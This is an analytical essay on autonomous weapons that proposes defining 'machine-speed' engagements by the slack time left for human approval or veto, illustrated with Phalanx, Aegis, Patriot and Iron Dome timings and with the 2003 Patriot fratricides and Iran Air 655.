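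Under the directive, the weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has already selected the aircraft and the score only determines when to fire. If the score also determines which aircraft the system fires at, the weapon is autonomous, and raising the threshold from 95 to 99.9 percent wouldn't change that.

White counts the Phalanx gun and the Iron Dome missile defence as predict-act systems already in service because they predict where a threat will be and fire automatically. This stretches the idea, since predicting where a rocket will be in one second is mostly physics, while predicting that an aircraft is about to attack means guessing what its pilot intends. A high score for a prediction of intent deserves much less trust.

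There is a good case that a preset threshold is a form of human control. The commander chose it, answers for it, and may well have exercised more judgment in a week of planning than an officer could in a two-second veto. White wants commanders to adjust the threshold to the situation, raising it almost to certainty in an ambiguous crisis and lowering it when a unit is under heavy attack. He wants the system to default to a restrained or defensive response when its confidence is low. He would also have special teams try to fool the software, and make staff officers reconstruct the reasoning behind its plans by hand at random intervals. A commander who did all this would understand his weapon better than many people who fire one manually.

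The case against starts from the fact that he approved only a class of situations, and the software decided that this aircraft fell within it. White himself warns that such systems act on prediction without understanding and will fail "beyond the reach of the humans nominally in charge". A commenter on White's article called a confidence score "calcified history", because it reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people settled months or years earlier. Annett and Giordano add that when authority moves back to design and authorization, designers, commanders and operators share it, which makes it less clear who answers for the result.

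Suppose engineers tested the software on equal numbers of hostile and civilian aircraft, and 95 percent of the aircraft that scored 95 were hostile. A score of 95 is then 19 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a civilian one. Suppose the commander then takes the system to a region with 99 civilian aircraft for every hostile one. If the software still assumes equal numbers, the odds that an aircraft scoring 95 is hostile are 19 to 99, a probability of about 16 percent. For an aircraft at the threshold to have a 95 percent chance of being hostile, the commander would have to set the threshold at about 99.95 instead of 95.

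Engineers can correct for this if they know the local traffic, but it is harder to correct for aircraft that look unlike anything in the training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly in Germany or Russia because the landscape is different. Such a model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so raising the threshold won't necessarily catch the error.

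A threshold therefore gives a commander control only as long as the number means what he thinks it means, and he can find that out only from results. Annett and Giordano point out that reports on a strike's results may pass through the same data systems that recommended it, in which case the commander is using the software to check itself. He needs independent evidence, such as wreckage or a pilot's report, before the system has acted many more times. If the system fires once a week and a team inspects every result, he can correct a bad threshold after one or two mistakes. If it fires a hundred times an hour and the inspection takes a day, it will have fired 2,400 times before he learns the result of the first strike.

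## From a millisecond figure to a two-part definition

Shaoyuan Wu is one of the few writers who attach a number to machine speed. *Strategic Discontinuity in AI-Enabled Warfare*, a working paper published in December 2025 by Wu's own research centre, EPINOVA, defines a machine-speed OODA loop as one that runs "below the threshold of meaningful human cognitive intervention". Wu adds that current systems typically fuse sensor data, classify and rank targets, and decide to engage within 1 to 50 milliseconds. People need seconds to minutes because they think slowly and have to communicate, verify what they see and get a superior's approval.

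The proposal therefore contains two tests for whether a loop runs at machine speed, and they often give different results. The criterion is that no person could meaningfully intervene in the loop, and the figure is a maximum duration of about 50 milliseconds.

### Testing the criterion and the figure

The criterion is usable because it ties speed to what a person can do. An analyst can apply it by comparing the slack, which is the time an engagement leaves for a person, with the time that person needs. It also accounts for differences between tasks, since five seconds may be enough to stop a launch on a prearranged cue but not to check a target.

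The criterion works better, though, if it refers to slack. Wu applies it to the length of the machine's loop and claims that a short loop "structurally precludes synchronous human participation". But a fire-control computer that calculates its aim in 20 milliseconds can still wait an hour for an officer. The officer loses his chance to take part when the target's deadline is too close, however long the computer's own steps take.

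The figure of 1 to 50 milliseconds fits computing steps such as classifying a radar track, but not most whole engagements. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. The sequence includes finding, tracking and identifying the target and timing the shot. In the earlier ship example, the machine time was seven seconds, or 140 times Wu's upper limit. When the fast missile appeared only five kilometres away, the slack was negative, so nobody could have intervened. That engagement therefore counts as machine-speed under Wu's criterion, even though it took far longer than Wu's figure allows.

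Wu nevertheless applies the figure to the Aegis, Iron Dome and Patriot missile defences, whose reaction windows supposedly last from milliseconds to "low tens of milliseconds". A missile at 900 metres per second covers 45 metres in 50 milliseconds, so a ship with a window that short would not detect the missile until it was 45 metres away. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the Aegis and Patriot timelines in seconds. It mentions milliseconds only for systems that protect vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles at very short range.

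Wu's figures also leave a gap between 50 milliseconds and a few seconds. A loop that gives a person 200 milliseconds is four times as long as Wu's upper limit, but it is still too fast for a person to react, because the average person needs 231 milliseconds to press a button even when expecting the signal. A loop that gives a person one second also falls in the gap, since that is enough time to press the button but hardly enough to judge a target.

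The lower limit is also a problem. Particles in the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, circle its 27-kilometre ring in about 0.09 milliseconds. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes failures that can bring such a machine to an unacceptable state within one or a few turns. Only very fast hardware can prevent this, by removing the beam. A loop that has to finish in two turns is about five times faster than Wu's range allows.

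Other machine loops are much slower than Wu's range. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) reports a simulated robot task in which the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol took 4.1 seconds of simulated time to make one decision. That decision produced a short program that controlled the robot for 1.4 seconds and finished the task before the model had to make another. A person could have reacted many times while the model was deciding, but would have been supervising a series of quick movements during the 1.4 seconds. A single figure for "the loop" would hide this difference.

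Wu reports no measurement behind the figure of 1 to 50 milliseconds and doesn't specify which events start and stop the clock. Some hardware probably completes the listed steps that quickly, but readers can't tell which hardware or how much of the engagement the figure covers.

The best defence of the figure is that it only illustrates the criterion. Wu gives the criterion first and says "typically" before giving the range. If the range is just an example, the gap above 50 milliseconds and the accelerator below one millisecond don't refute the definition. This is probably the fairest reading, but it means somebody still has to supply the measurement for a definition that Wu presents as "explicit" and "measurable". Wu also later uses milliseconds as evidence that people can't supervise missile defences, and an illustrative number can't support that conclusion.

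Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require five seconds for lethal decisions. This figure has a better basis because the group started from human performance. It cites driving studies in which people couldn't build even minimal awareness of their situation in under about three seconds and kept improving until about seven. For an upper limit, it cites combat research in which position reports delayed by ten seconds made identification worse. But that finding is about old data, so it is weak evidence for how long an officer should have to think. A single number would also have to cover both a practised stop command and a strike on a building, which need very different amounts of time.

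### Adding the human role to the timing

Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls "meaningful human control" useless without further refinement and has already proposed assessing time, geography and discernment. The definition below uses only the time factor. It combines slack and human response times, as set out in the earlier sections, with the functional categories, which describe the role that the weapon gives a person. It is a proposal, and no armed force or treaty body has adopted it.

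Let S be the slack, V the time a person needs to veto an engagement, and A the longer time he needs to approve one. Both V and A include a buffer for slow people and bad days. The timing of an engagement then falls into one of three bands:

- If S ≥ A, there is time for approval.
- If V ≤ S < A, there is time only for a veto.
- If S < V, there is time for neither.

V and A depend on the task. The working ranges were 2 to 10 seconds for a veto and 30 seconds to 10 minutes for an approval, so an analyst has to choose values that suit the crew and the decision. Suppose an officer needs 8 seconds to veto and 40 to approve. The ship with 82 seconds of slack then has time for approval, the ship with 23 seconds has time only for a veto, and the ship with 3 seconds has time for neither.

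The function also has three possible values: the system may wait for approval, accept a veto, or act on prior authorization alone. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes approval from veto by whether the engagement goes ahead if the person does nothing. Under prior authorization alone, nobody can stop that particular engagement.

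An engagement is a machine-speed loop *in the strict sense* if a human has no time to approve or veto it and the system acts on prior authorization alone.

The machine must also be able to meet the deadline, so S can't be negative. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* describes accelerator failures that leave too little time for any system to detect, decide and act. Automating the decision doesn't help in such cases. A ship in that position has to rely on protection that works without a decision, such as armour, or detect the missile sooner.

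Older scales of human control tend to mention time for only some of their levels. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) lists five levels, one of which gives a person "restricted time to veto" the machine's choice. At the level above it, a person must approve the target before the attack, but this covers both an officer who has all day and one who has four seconds. Sharkey does treat sufficient time as a condition of control in his discussion, so a time requirement would be easy to add.

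A single score can hide a lack of time to intervene, though it would be simpler than two separate answers. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) rate human control from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and add up the weighted results. The time dimension, weighted at 0.10, covers the period from when an action becomes observable to when it becomes irreversible. A system with zero for time and perfect scores on the other four dimensions would get 0.90. It would pass the 0.875 threshold they calculate for a target with an 85 percent chance of being civilian, even though nobody could intervene. They say that the weights are illustrative and that an assessor must check each dimension separately as well as the total. For timing and function, the separate checks are enough without a total.

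### The nine combinations

Three timing bands and three functions give nine combinations.

| | Time for approval | Time only for a veto | Time for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waits for approval** | An officer can judge each target | Approval comes late or without proper checks | Approval comes late or by reflex |
| **Accepts a veto** | An officer has more time than a veto needs | The veto can work | The veto exists only on paper |
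| **Prior authorization alone** | Commanders chose to do without approval | Commanders chose to do without a veto | Machine-speed loop in the strict sense |

The human role matches the available time along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Above the diagonal, the procedure requires more human judgment than the time allows, while below it the weapon leaves people a smaller role than they have time for.

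Suppose an officer needs 40 seconds to review an engagement properly before approving it, but has only 23 seconds of slack. If he takes the full 40, the missile hits the ship. If he approves after 20, he has probably skipped some of the checks he was there to make. A US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons similarly said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment (quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020).

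The navy could fix this mismatch by replacing approval with a veto, which takes less time, or by improving the display or the radar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software security, offers a stricter rule. If the decision window is shorter than the time a competent person needs for a review, nobody can properly approve each action, so the organisation must either let the machine act within limits set beforehand or not automate the action. People must be able to undo whatever the machine does within those limits. The rule is hard to apply to weapons because shooting down an aircraft can't be undone, whereas blocking a suspicious network address for an hour can.

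When a weapon requires approval but there is no time for anyone to approve or veto its action, the consequences depend on what the weapon is for. A ship's gun that waits for an officer who can't answer in time is badly designed, because the ship may be lost during the wait. A drone that waits for approval to attack a truck may lose the truck, but its commander might well accept the wait as a safeguard, since he would rather lose some targets than hit the wrong ones.

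A veto without enough time to use it is worse in one respect than no veto. If the officer has three seconds and needs eight, the weapon will fire as it would have without him, but the record will show that an officer was supervising it. An investigator who looked only at the weapon's function might blame him for failing to stop something he had too little time to understand.

Sharkey would reject the veto even if the officer had somewhat longer to use it. He thinks a short veto leaves no room for doubt, and that it undermines the legal presumptions protecting civilians because the attack happens unless somebody objects. He also rejects having people approve targets that a program has selected. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who approved the computer's recommendations became significantly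 less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

His objection shows that an officer in the top-left combination has the time and authority to judge the target but may not use them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) refers to reports of officers in an active conflict who spent as little as twenty seconds approving a targeting system's output, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. If those targets would have stayed where they were for an hour, the officers had slack, and their haste came from the way their organisation worked. Calling it "machine speed" would make it sound unavoidable.

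Below the diagonal, commanders have delegated more than the time available required. The loitering munition that dives on a radar without human approval, despite having ten minutes of fuel left, is an example of slow autonomy. If the officer was left out because of jamming, a better radio might restore the human role.

A less obvious case is a gun that fires automatically five seconds after detection even though the ship has 23 seconds of slack. The designers could add an eight-second countdown and still have 15 seconds left. They might decide against it, perhaps because they want time for a second shot. That reason would be legitimate, but it would also reduce the slack to three seconds, and the gun would then be running a machine-speed loop.

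Having a weapon accept a veto when there is time for approval is a choice about which error to risk. With 82 seconds of slack, the captain could require approval. He may prefer a veto because his ship will still defend itself if the officer is hurt or distracted, but in that case the weapon will also fire at an airliner.

### A raid by four missiles, and by twelve

Suppose several missiles appear at the same moment, the ship has 20 seconds of slack against each, and one officer takes five seconds to approve each engagement. The 30 seconds given earlier as the minimum for a quick approval would be too long to approve even one. Five seconds is realistic only if he has already decided that anything approaching from this direction above a certain speed is hostile, and just has to check that each track fits that description.

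At five seconds each, he approves engagements after 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds. He can therefore handle four missiles, although he has no time to spare. Twelve missiles would take him a minute. If c is the number of officers, r is the time per approval and n is the number of missiles they can handle, then

n = c × ⌊S/r⌋

where the brackets mean that S/r is rounded down, because an approval that is only partly finished is no use. Three officers could approve all twelve engagements if each had four tracks of his own and didn't need to consult the others.

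With only one officer, eight of the missiles will run out of slack before he has looked at them. If the system requires approval, it won't fire at those eight. If the captain has authorized it to engage missiles the officer can't get to without his approval, it will run eight machine-speed loops in the strict sense. It will still wait for approval in the other four engagements, which happen at the same time and use the same radar and launcher.

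The officer might instead approve an attack on the whole raid, perhaps in ten seconds. This would keep a person in the decision, but he would be judging the raid as a group. If an airliner were flying behind the missiles and the radar had included it in the raid, he would have approved an attack on the airliner too.

When the missiles arrive matters as much as how many there are. If the twelve missiles appear five seconds apart, and each leaves 20 seconds of slack from the moment it appears, the same officer can approve each engagement before the next missile appears. An attacker who wants to keep him out of the decision has to make the missiles arrive together.

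This is why "machine-speed" applies to an engagement, not a weapon. Similarly, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose if-then rules to establish how much human control the law requires on "each single use" of a weapon system, depending partly on where it is deployed and how it will perform its task. A weapon's function can also change without any change to the equipment. Tan points out that armed forces use some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous ones purely because of doctrine and policy.

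CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would instead treat a whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would include the software that proposes targets, which a definition based on the gun or missile leaves out. It wouldn't settle the question of speed, because one kill chain may target both a missile launcher that is about to move and a bridge that will still be there next year.

A buyer or a legislator still needs to describe a weapon before anyone uses it, and can do so by stating the conditions, as in "one officer can approve up to four simultaneous engagements with 20 seconds of slack; beyond that, the system fires on prior authorization". This description is longer than "human on the loop", but a test crew can check whether it is true.

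### Human times vary

One objection is that V and A aren't fixed. A rested officer may need four seconds for a task that takes a tired officer ten, so an engagement could change bands when the watch changes.

Engineers handle this by using a distribution instead of an average. *InSight-R* (2025), a study of risk in nuclear control rooms, treats the time operators need as log-normal, with a spread parameter of 0.28. With that spread, one operator in 20 takes more than about 1.6 times the median, or 7.9 seconds if the median approval takes five.

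If the officer's times follow this curve and vary independently, he will fail to finish four approvals in 20 seconds in nearly six raids out of ten. With three missiles, he will fail in about one raid in 20, so a captain who wants 95 percent reliability should count on roughly three approvals. Even this may be optimistic, because a spread measured in nuclear control rooms may be too small for a crew under fire, and an officer who is slow with one missile will probably be slow with the next.

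The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* shows how to set a pass mark when performance varies. To count as reliable, an action must succeed at a high rate with different crews and under somewhat different conditions, so one success in three attempts isn't enough. A navy could similarly define V as the time within which, say, 95 percent of its crews correctly stop a false engagement in a drill. The percentage would be a policy decision, and a cautious government might want 99.

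Some engagements will still lie close to a boundary. If crews need between six and ten seconds for a veto and the slack is eight seconds, only some crews could veto in time. Saying so is more useful than adopting a definition that puts the engagement firmly on one side.

### The enemy sets the window

A second complaint is that an opponent can change the classification by buying faster missiles or launching more of them. An engagement that allowed approval last year could then allow neither approval nor veto this year.

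That is true, but the definition should reflect it, because the officer has lost his chance to decide. The defender also has some influence, since he can detect the missile sooner, use a faster interceptor or put more officers on watch. The classification has to state the threat it assumes, as a ship's specification does.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes the bolder claim that an enemy who removes people from his loop will run at machine speed while a force that keeps them will fall orders of magnitude behind. This confuses the enemy's decision cycle with the defender's window to respond. If the enemy cuts his launch decision from ten minutes to one second, his missile still takes 31 seconds to fly from the ship's horizon to the ship, so the defending officer has as much slack as before. Faster decisions do shorten the window if they let the enemy launch more missiles together or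 redirect them in flight in response to the ship's actions. Analysts can measure those effects and shouldn't assume them just because the enemy uses AI.

The enemy's influence on the window creates one danger. If the system switches to automatic fire when more than four missiles appear, an enemy who learns this can send five cheap decoys to take the officer out of the decision. He might do this when a civilian aircraft is nearby, hoping the ship will shoot it down. A captain can reduce this risk by keeping the threshold secret, or by requiring approval to fire in certain directions however many targets appear. Neither measure helps if the decoys come from the same direction as real missiles.

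Nobody can know S exactly during an attack, either. The radar may misjudge the missile's speed, and the missile may accelerate at the end. If planners always assume the worst missile an enemy might have, almost every engagement will seem machine-speed, and they will delegate it. A more reasonable practice would be to calculate the slack for several named threats and let the system use the human role that fits the track it detects.

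### States could game the measure

Wu concedes that states may understate the risk category of their own systems to keep their freedom of action, and overstate that of their rivals' systems to discredit them. States could misstate slack in the same way. A government that wants to do without a veto can start the clock late, assume an unusually fast missile, or set aside time for a second shot that its crews would never take. A government that wants to appear careful can do the opposite, or advertise a veto with a countdown of a fifth of a second.

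Nayak and colleagues warn that if designers tune a system to pass narrowly, it will fail when someone else scores it. Any definition with boundaries has this weakness. If the government has to publish the assumptions behind a definition based on slack, critics can at least see them. The definition should include which events start and stop the clock, the assumed threat, the number of officers, the time each person needs, and how long the weapon actually holds fire. A critic can then substitute a slower missile and see whether the engagement moves to another band.

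Tests make some of these claims harder to fake. The nuclear guide calls for timed demonstrations in which crews carry out the actions as far as possible, so a plant can't rely on an estimate alone. A navy could run the same kind of drill, mixing in false targets without telling the crew when they will appear. Inspectors should choose the crew, since a navy that picks its best officers will get a flattering value for V.

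Records from real operations would help too. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the proposed American rules would require systems to include methods for intervention or termination and to keep records of target selection data and logic. If those records also showed when the radar first detected the target, when the officer saw it, when he responded and when the weapon fired, an auditor could compare the slack with the time he was given.

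Foreign governments would rarely see such records, because the records would reveal how much warning a ship needs. Those governments could check the weapon's physical limits, such as the height of its radar and the speed of its interceptor, but not its software settings or the size of its crew. The definition therefore suits a country's own weapons reviews and legislators better than arms control, unless states agree to inspections, which they have so far shown little sign of doing.

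## Missile defence and vehicle protection

Many claims about machine speed, including Wu's, are based on missile defences. Armed forces publish few timings for these weapons, so outsiders mostly estimate them from published ranges and assumed speeds. In one of the few official figures, a British inquiry found that a Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That is about 1,200 times as long as the 50 milliseconds at the top of Wu's range.

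### Active protection for tanks

The clearest case of a machine-speed loop is a system that protects a single vehicle. Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, defends tanks against rockets and guided missiles. Its radar detects an approaching rocket, a computer works out whether it will hit the tank, and if so, a launcher on the turret fires a tight spray of metal at the rocket.

A rocket flying at 300 metres per second covers 100 metres in 0.33 seconds and 50 metres in 0.17. Fired from 50 metres, it would arrive before the average volunteer in Woods and colleagues' reaction test had pressed the button. From 100 metres, the volunteer would have a tenth of a second to spare, but only if the radar, computer and launcher took no time. Many rocket-propelled grenades start more slowly. An RPG-7 grenade leaves its launcher at roughly 115 metres per second, and at that speed it would cover 100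 metres in 0.87 seconds, still less than half the time a trained and waiting person needs for a veto.

Trophy's detailed performance is secret, but this conclusion doesn't depend on its speed because the slack can't be longer than the rocket's flight. If the machine's own steps took 0.2 seconds, the slack for a rocket fired from 50 metres would be negative.

It is less clear whether a crew could supervise active protection against longer shots. A guided missile flying at 200 metres per second takes 15 seconds to cover three kilometres. The crew might have time for a veto if the radar detected the missile at launch, but they would have two seconds at most if it did so at 400 metres. A claim that no crew could supervise active protection against guided missiles is therefore incomplete without the detection distance.

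The crew makes its decisions earlier. A commander can switch the system on before driving into a street where he expects an ambush, and switch it off when infantry walk beside the tank, because the spray might hit them.

### A Phalanx engagement, step by step

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for close defence. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), an official fact file, describes it as an inner layer against missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defences. An engagement in automatic control has six steps:

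1. *Search.* A radar on the gun mount scans the area around the ship.
2. *Evaluate.* The computer works out which objects threaten the ship and ranks the first six at a distance of about 9,100 metres.
3. *Track.* A second radar follows the chosen target while motors turn the gun towards it at up to about 115 degrees per second.
4. *Fire.* The gun opens fire when the target is about 3,600 metres away, at 75 rounds per second.
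5. *Correct.* The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, so the computer can measure the miss and move the stream of fire.
6. *Assess.* The computer judges whether it has destroyed the target, stops firing and turns to the next one.

The Navy publishes these functions and the rate of fire, but not the reaction time. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy, refers to "automated responses that exceed human reaction times" but gives no figure for the system's reaction time or a human's. The distances of 9,100 and 3,600 metres come from NavWeaps, an unofficial reference site, which puts the gun's maximum effective range at only 1,490 metres. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives a range of 300 metres to five kilometres, but rates the gun's effectiveness as low inside 500 metres and beyond a few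 kilometres.

The sources may disagree partly because they measure the range at different points. If the gun opens fire when a missile is 3,600 metres away, its bullets would meet the missile about two kilometres from the ship, assuming the bullets travel at 1,100 metres per second and the missile at 900. The actual distance would be somewhat shorter because bullets slow down.

Suppose the machine needs three seconds to evaluate and track a missile, and the captain wants the gun to open fire at 3,600 metres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second takes about 18 seconds to fly from 9,100 metres to 3,600, which leaves 15 seconds for an operator to intervene. A missile at 900 metres per second takes six seconds, which leaves three. The gun could open fire later, but that would shorten an already brief firing window, since the faster missile flies from 3,600 metres to 500 in 3.4 seconds.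 An operator who needs eight seconds to veto could therefore stop the gun before it fires at the slower missile, but not the faster one. The operator may need less time if the ship's main radar has already given a warning.

In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to destroy an anti-ship missile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* puts the missile about a mile from the ship. At 300 metres per second, a missile would cover a nautical mile in about six seconds. The crew probably had longer than that to respond, because their time began when the ship first detected the missile. A defence official declined to explain why the ship had used the gun instead of a longer-range weapon.

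### Aegis and its operating modes

Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, connects a ship's main radar to its longer-range missiles and other weapons. Public descriptions generally distinguish several modes. In manual operation, people carry out the main steps of an engagement. In semi-automatic operation, the software prepares the engagement and a person fires. In an automatic mode often called Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that fits criteria the crew have set, unless somebody stops it. Crews call these criteria doctrine statements and can restrict them by direction, speed, height and distance.

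Aegis therefore has no single functional value, because a captain can require approval in one direction and allow automatic fire in another.

The time available also depends on the ship's interceptor. The ship in the earlier example detected missiles flying at 300 and 900 metres per second when they were 27.6 kilometres away. According to the National Research Council, the Sea Sparrow, a short-range interceptor on American carriers and some other ships, takes up to 25 seconds to reach a target 6.5 kilometres away. The slower missile covers 7.5 kilometres in that time, so to hit it at that range, the ship has to launch when the missile is 14 kilometres away, about 45 seconds after it crosses the horizon. The faster missile covers 22.5 kilometres, so the ship would have to launch when the missile is 29 kilometres away and still beyond the horizon.

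That first long-range shot is impossible in any mode. A later interception at 1.5 kilometres, after a flight of about six seconds, would still leave about 23 seconds between detection and launch, minus the time the machine's own steps take. The council describes the Sea Sparrow's fire control as automatic, with people there only to intervene, so the operator has a veto.

### Patriot and Iron Dome

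Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with it as an engineering psychologist. Patriot needs an operator's authorization to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

The Army took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little to confuse with a warhead. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence what the software does next.

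Hawley thinks the details of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex and too fast for people to carry out. By a rough estimate, they may still have time to approve or veto a launch. Suppose a missile approaches at 1,500 metres per second and the radar detects it 90 kilometres away, a minute before impact. If the interception has to happen ten seconds before impact, tracking takes five seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 15, then 30 seconds remain for a human decision. An officer at the console could veto the launch and might manage a quick approval, but could hardly consult another headquarters.

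Iron Dome defends Israeli towns against rockets with ranges of about 4 to 70 kilometres. Its radar tracks a rocket, the computer predicts where it will land, and the battery does not fire at rockets that will fall on open ground. In most public descriptions, an operator approves the launch, though some suggest the system can also fire automatically.

Official warning times roughly indicate how long defenders have to respond. Israel's Home Front Command gives people near Gaza about 15 seconds to reach shelter after the siren, and people in Tel Aviv about 90 seconds. Calculated flight times are similar. If we ignore air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees over a distance of R metres flies for √(2R/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. That is 29 seconds for 4 kilometres, 45 seconds for 10 kilometres and 90 seconds for 40 kilometres.

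Suppose the radar detects each rocket five seconds after launch, tracking takes five seconds, the interceptor flies for ten, and the interception must happen five seconds before impact. The slack is then about 4, 20 and 65 seconds respectively. With the earlier figures of eight seconds for a veto and 40 for an approval, the nearest rocket leaves time for neither, the middle one only for a veto, and the farthest for an approval. Iron Dome can therefore fall into any of the three timing bands, depending on how far away the rocket is launched.

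### The two aircraft Patriot shot down in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed.

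The inquiry found several contributory causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that its crew couldn't see. The battery did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had only a relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide instead of the threat known in Iraq, and the Tornado met them as it came in to land.

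A minute is long enough for a quick approval, so this was not strictly a machine-speed loop. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A Patriot platoon leader quoted in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) similarly complains about practice battles in which so much happens at once that crews learn to "just react".

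The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of failure. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and was not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

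On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Central Command's findings, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery came to the same conclusion and decided that it was under attack. The reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The agreement between three crews must have seemed like strong evidence, but the crews were hearing each other's reports and two of them had the same kind of radar.

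Hawley describes the order differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. Then interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but a battery in automatic mode fires as soon as a launcher is ready, and one did. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

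If Central Command is right, people approved a launch on bad information, but if Hawley is right, nobody knowingly approved it. In Hawley's account, the change from standby to ready amounted to approval, and the officer either didn't know that or forgot it under pressure. Control that depends on two settings in two places is easy to misunderstand. Neither account gives the number of seconds the officer had.

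The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas during the campaign. Patriot engaged all nine, at least eight successfully, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. Patriot mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, or about once per 20,000 sorties, but because there were only nine genuine targets, those two mistakes made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements.

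The board blamed poor IFF, weak links between air-defence systems, and a "largely automatic" operating protocol in which operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

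The Air Force reacted more drastically and forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive before that authorization could be given, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

### Iran Air 655

The Patriot crews believed incorrect information. On 3 July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard after misreading information that was largely correct.

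The ship opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 9.43, four minutes before Iran Air Flight 655 took off, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. After take-off, the ship called the aircraft seven times on military and civilian emergency frequencies before the captain, Will Rogers, launched two missiles about seven minutes into the flight. The crew didn't try the air traffic control frequencies, where Snopes says an airliner would have been most responsive.

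Rogers's crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the first official account had the aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour, but Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that it had been climbing inside its air corridor at no more than 475. Crew members also remembered a military IFF code, but every console had shown a code that civilian aircraft also use.

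Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reports that Fogarty attributed the misreadings to the stress of combat. In *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing*, an official told the Los Angeles Times that there had been "no problems with Aegis". But Aegis may have contributed to the error. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines whether somebody confused the airliner's computer-assigned track number with another aircraft's. If so, a person could have asked for the airliner's altitude and got the other aircraft's, partly because of how the system labelled its tracks.

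The false report of a descent can't explain the whole decision. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the report came after Rogers had permission to fire and 20 to 30 seconds before he fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Somebody could have rechecked the aircraft's altitude in that time, but Rogers was also directing a battle against the boats. The Defense Secretary approved the inquiry's findings as amended and had an administrative censure withdrawn, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

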